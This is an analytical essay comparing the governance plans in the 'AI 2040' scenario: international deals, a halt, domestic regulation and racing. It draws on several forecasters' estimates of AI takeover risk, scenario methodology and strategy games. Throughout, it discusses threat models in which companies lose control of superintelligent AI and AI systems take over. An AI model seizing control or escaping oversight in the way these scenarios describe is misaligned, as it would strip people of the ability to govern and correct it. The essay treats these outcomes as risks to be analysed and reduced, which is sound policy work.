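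The American government in this version considers a joint pause with China, but the pause would need verification technology that is not ready. The story is a warning about starting a unilateral slowdown too late. By then, the most dangerous model may already be in a rival's data centre, and the country that slows down loses its lead at once.

### What happens without a deal in *AI 2040*

If the United States keeps racing in *AI 2040*, AI software research speeds up from 5 times today's pace in early 2030 to 10,000 times a year later, when superintelligence arrives. *AI 2040* calls this plan "atrocious". It predicts that companies would lose control of their AI, and warns that a president or chief executive who kept control could become a dictator. It also says other nuclear powers might start a war to avoid being dominated.

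In Hamamoto's account of Plan C, the president spends a year talking to company leaders and foreign governments. Britain, France, India, Japan and others push for a deal. China insists on checking American compliance for itself, but the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres, and the talks fail. The leading company pauses anyway until its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety and still move faster than China, and the race resumes. The authors consider this better than racing "but still a bad plan", because the safety teams are too small and too rushed.

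Plan B starts with an American-led coalition and a merger of the main American AI companies into one project under the president. Foreign governments again get no good answer when they ask how they can check what the Americans are doing. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to the AIs and moving closer to war. The authors have "complicated feelings" about this plan, which could allow more time than Plan C. They worry that a government would carry out the sabotage without the slowdown.

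In both alternative stories, the deal fails because the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors, while in Plan A it admits them. Much of the difference between the plans therefore comes from different assumptions about this one decision. This makes the alternatives look somewhat less promising than they are, since an American government competent enough to carry out Plan A would probably also carry out Plan C better than the government in that story does.

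Plan S also has an agreement, but this one bans research into better algorithms and stops large training runs. By the end of 2030, the agreement's members control 99 percent of the world's AI compute. AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows at least tenfold.

### How much safety each plan buys

Lifland estimates the risk of takeover at 75 percent in a race, 55 percent under domestic regulation and 28 percent under Plan A. By these figures, the United States could achieve 20 points of the 47-point reduction without China, but would need a deal for the other 27. In the AI Futures Project's August example, domestic limits reduced the risk to about 40 percent rather than 55, but that assumed a well-run ceiling on risk.

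Extra time can't explain all of these differences in risk. Plan C gains only about five weeks over a race, yet Lifland estimates its risk is 15 points lower. Going from domestic regulation to Plan A adds four and a half years and lowers the risk by 27 points. Either the first few weeks are extraordinarily valuable or, more likely, a company willing to slow down at all would also spend more on safety and take warnings more seriously. In that case, some of the benefit of a slowdown comes from having careful people in charge, and a government that forced careless companies to wait five weeks would get much less of that benefit.

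Resources also seem to have sharply diminishing returns. Lifland estimates that safety work would get 500,000 H100-years of compute in a race and 100 billion under Plan A, which is 200,000 times as much. The equivalent human effort would rise 5,000-fold, from 200 researcher-years to a million, but the risk under Plan A would still be more than one in four.

Plan A's own estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 19 to 30 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a lower number in July, when he told Rodriguez and Cox that even with Plan A there was roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He compared this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", which would be a one-in-six chance, or about 17 percent. He may have had a well-executed version of the plan in mind, or he may think that some AI takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe.

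In October 2025, Greenblatt put the risk under the most cooperative plan at 7 percent. Nine months later Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, apparently put the risk under its Plan A at 19 percent or more. The two plans differ, and the later figure also covers clumsy versions of Plan A. Still, 7 percent is the lowest available estimate of the risk under an agreement, so quoting it alone could mislead.

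### Which assumptions change the ranking

The difficulty of alignment probably matters most. For the story in which the leading company uses up its lead, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead at a third and Greenblatt at 20. No author puts the risk under Plan A below 19 percent, so a deal hardly reduces the risk on Greenblatt's figures. On Kokotajlo's, it cuts the risk by more than half. This comparison is rough because the first figures are for a single story and the Plan A figures are for many possible versions. Someone with Greenblatt's view could still want a deal, but mainly to prevent war or keep power from becoming concentrated.

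If alignment is much harder than any of the scenarios assume, Plan S becomes a better choice than Plan A. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to settle on wrong answers. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that would persuade governments to stop altogether.

A domestic slowdown does nearly as well as a deal if alignment is fairly easy, and a halt does best if alignment is extremely hard. *AI 2040*'s recommendation is strongest when the difficulty is somewhere between those two levels.

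Takeoff speed affects how much any slowdown is worth. Lifland estimates that in a race, it would take a year to get from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over. If it took six years even without a deal, companies would have as much time as they get under Plan A, though nothing would make them use it well. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagrees with such sceptics about the danger but thinks anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, which seems fair.

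The size of the American lead matters only for the plans without a deal. Lifland's figure for domestic regulation is lower than the year the AI Futures Project now thinks the United States could gain. With a two-year lead, American regulation alone could gain as much time as sabotage does in Plan B, without the risk of war.

The main question in choosing between the two kinds of deal is how long each would last. The main objection raised against a halt is that it would eventually collapse. But a halt is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who know little about AI are less likely to ruin it. Someone who trusted the governments to stay in a deal but not to regulate AI competently should prefer the halt.

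Fear of concentrated power changes the ranking less than one might expect. Lifland also estimated the chance of a "great future" at 42 percent under Plan A, 25 percent under domestic regulation and 10 percent in a race. Dividing each by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover gives the chance of a great future if there is no takeover, which is roughly 58, 56 and 40 percent. On these numbers, Plan A's advantage over domestic regulation comes almost entirely from preventing takeovers, even though the plan is meant to spread power widely.

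That result depends on counting a dictatorship run by an American president or chief executive as a disaster too. Someone who mainly feared a Chinese victory would rate domestic regulation more highly, because it keeps the United States ahead, and would dislike a deal that lets China catch up.

A deal could also produce an authoritarian regime. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A accepted that the two governments might begin with Plan A and drift into a version with more surveillance, but thought the same was true of the other plans. The defender thought only Plan S could plausibly be considered less worrying in this respect. Barnett and Scher are less sure even of that. They rate the risk of a harmful regime becoming permanent as medium under their halt and high under a US national project.

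### When an unlikely plan is worth attempting

*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent and of a race at 25 to 50 percent. The estimate for anything similar to Plan A is 5 to 20 percent. Whether such an unlikely plan is worth attempting depends on what happens if the attempt fails.

Suppose an American government could definitely get domestic regulation, which gives a 45 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. It could instead try for Plan A, which gives a 72 percent chance if the attempt succeeds. If *p* is the probability of success and *F* is the chance of avoiding a takeover after a failure, the overall chance is 0.72*p* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and the attempt is better when this is above 0.45.

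| What the country falls back on if the attempt fails | Chance of avoiding takeover then (*F*) | How likely the deal must be |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 45% | Any chance is enough |
| A pause by the leading company | 40% | Above 16% |
| A race | 25% | Above 43% |

If an attempt at a deal has a 10 percent chance of success and the fallback is domestic regulation, the attempt raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 45 to about 48 percent. If the fallback is a race, the attempt lowers that chance to about 30 percent. The result depends far more on the fallback than on whether the chance of a deal is 5 or 15 percent.

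This is a strong reason for the United States to regulate its own companies before or during negotiations instead of waiting for China. Kokotajlo reached the same conclusion for a different reason. He told Lawfare that he regrets writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal, because he now thinks China is more likely to join a system the United States has already started.

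Domestic regulation is also uncertain, and the authors give it only an 8 to 25 percent chance. If a government that tried to regulate had an even chance of success and would otherwise end up in a race, it would have a 35 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. Trying for a deal, with a race as the only fallback, would be better if the deal had more than about a 21 percent chance of succeeding.

The 3 to 15 percent odds for Plan A include the possibility that governments never try, so a president who seriously wanted it would have a better chance, though nobody knows how much better. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, argues that the case against a deal is not obviously stronger than the case against limiting nuclear weapons was in the late 1940s. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which, according to the review, was not hopelessly far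 from working. But the two superpowers did not sign a test ban until 1963, and an AI agreement that took 17 years would come too late to be useful.

Greenblatt concluded from a similar set of plans that most effort should go into the two in which companies do the work with little outside help. Someone can accept this and still think an agreement would be much safer, because priorities also depend on what a person can influence. A researcher at an AI company can improve its safety work next week but has almost no influence over Xi Jinping. A president can negotiate with Xi but has little direct effect on a company's safety work, so the two can set different priorities from the same estimates.

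### The case for writing plans as stories

The AI Futures Project uses a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". The writer tells a detailed and plausible story in which a plan is carried out, and treats any step they can't make believable as a weakness in the plan. Kokotajlo thinks many ambitious plans for AI fail this test, and that people who expect to muddle through should also have to describe how that would happen.

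Writing detailed scenarios has been useful because it exposes specific problems. Tom Davidson could calculate what would happen after a collapse because *AI 2040* said how many chips there would be, and 1a3orn could object to the lack of a procedure for disputes because there was a specific deal to examine. A general call for international cooperation would have been too vague for either criticism. Kokotajlo's regret about the order of events is another example, because the mistake is easier to see in a year-by-year story than in a list of principles.

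Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had wanted its forecast to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail. That is a more modest aim than describing the most likely future, and readers can easily forget the difference.

Plans have the same problem when every step must succeed. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends. If a plan has eight independent conditions and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is 43 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 17 percent. Alternatives improve the odds, since a step that can succeed in either of two independent ways, each 80 percent likely, has a 96 percent chance of success.

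Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, at first thought that *AI 2040* needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was still the best available. Mowshowitz adds that every real future contains unlikely events. Both are right that the improbability of the exact story is no objection, since the plan doesn't require China to build data centres in Canada specifically, for example. The plan should be judged by whether it still works when some of the details change. Greenblatt thinks it does, because verification and transparency would achieve a lot by themselves.

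Another difficulty is telling hopes from predictions. Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of *AI 2040*, complained in his essay "Selective Optimism" that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied that a supplement explains this. That answers the complaint for careful readers, but few people will read more than the story.

The odds for *AI 2040*'s plans also come from only five people, who wrote the scenario together. One of them had written an earlier set of plans labeled with similar letters. All five rated a race the most likely path, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate forecasts would be. Their estimates change easily. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Kokotajlo raised the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that of a race from 30 to 20 percent.

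Using outside experts would help make the scenarios more independent of one another. The European think tank CFG built its AI scenarios with structured feedback from an independent group. But it also took informal advice from other scenario writers, including the AI 2027 team, so its scenarios aren't fully independent of the others.

The most serious omission for the question of a slowdown is tacit reciprocity, in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China does the same. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was "not even on this table of options", and none of the other sets includes it as a separate plan either. This omission makes the choice between a long agreement and a short American slowdown look starker than it may be.

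### What games can add

Kokotajlo considers war games a stricter test than written scenarios, because a scenario's writer controls every character, while in a game other players can disrupt the plan. He often cites the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of the Japanese navy's rehearsals, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way.

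In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. After 43 games over about four years, its facilitators reported that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that company and national interests were hard to reconcile.

This supports the case for an agreement, but only weakly. The lessons come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison of games with and without a deal. The designers also decide how dangerous racing is, how fast AI improves and how easily players can spy on one another. If the rules make an unrestrained race likely to end in disaster, players will find that they need to cooperate. Players who give up a lead also don't have to answer to voters or generals, as real leaders might.

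Games are much better for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how often it would. One good opponent who hides a data centre or refuses an inspection can expose a flaw that its planners missed, as happened in Japan's war games before Midway, and the flaw is real even if it appears in only one game out of 43. Organisers could fill the gap in the written scenarios by having an American team slow down without a deal, giving the Chinese team realistic information about the slowdown, and seeing how it responds. Repeating the game with different beliefs about the risk would show whether players respond to danger as the stag hunt model predicts, but not what Xi believes.
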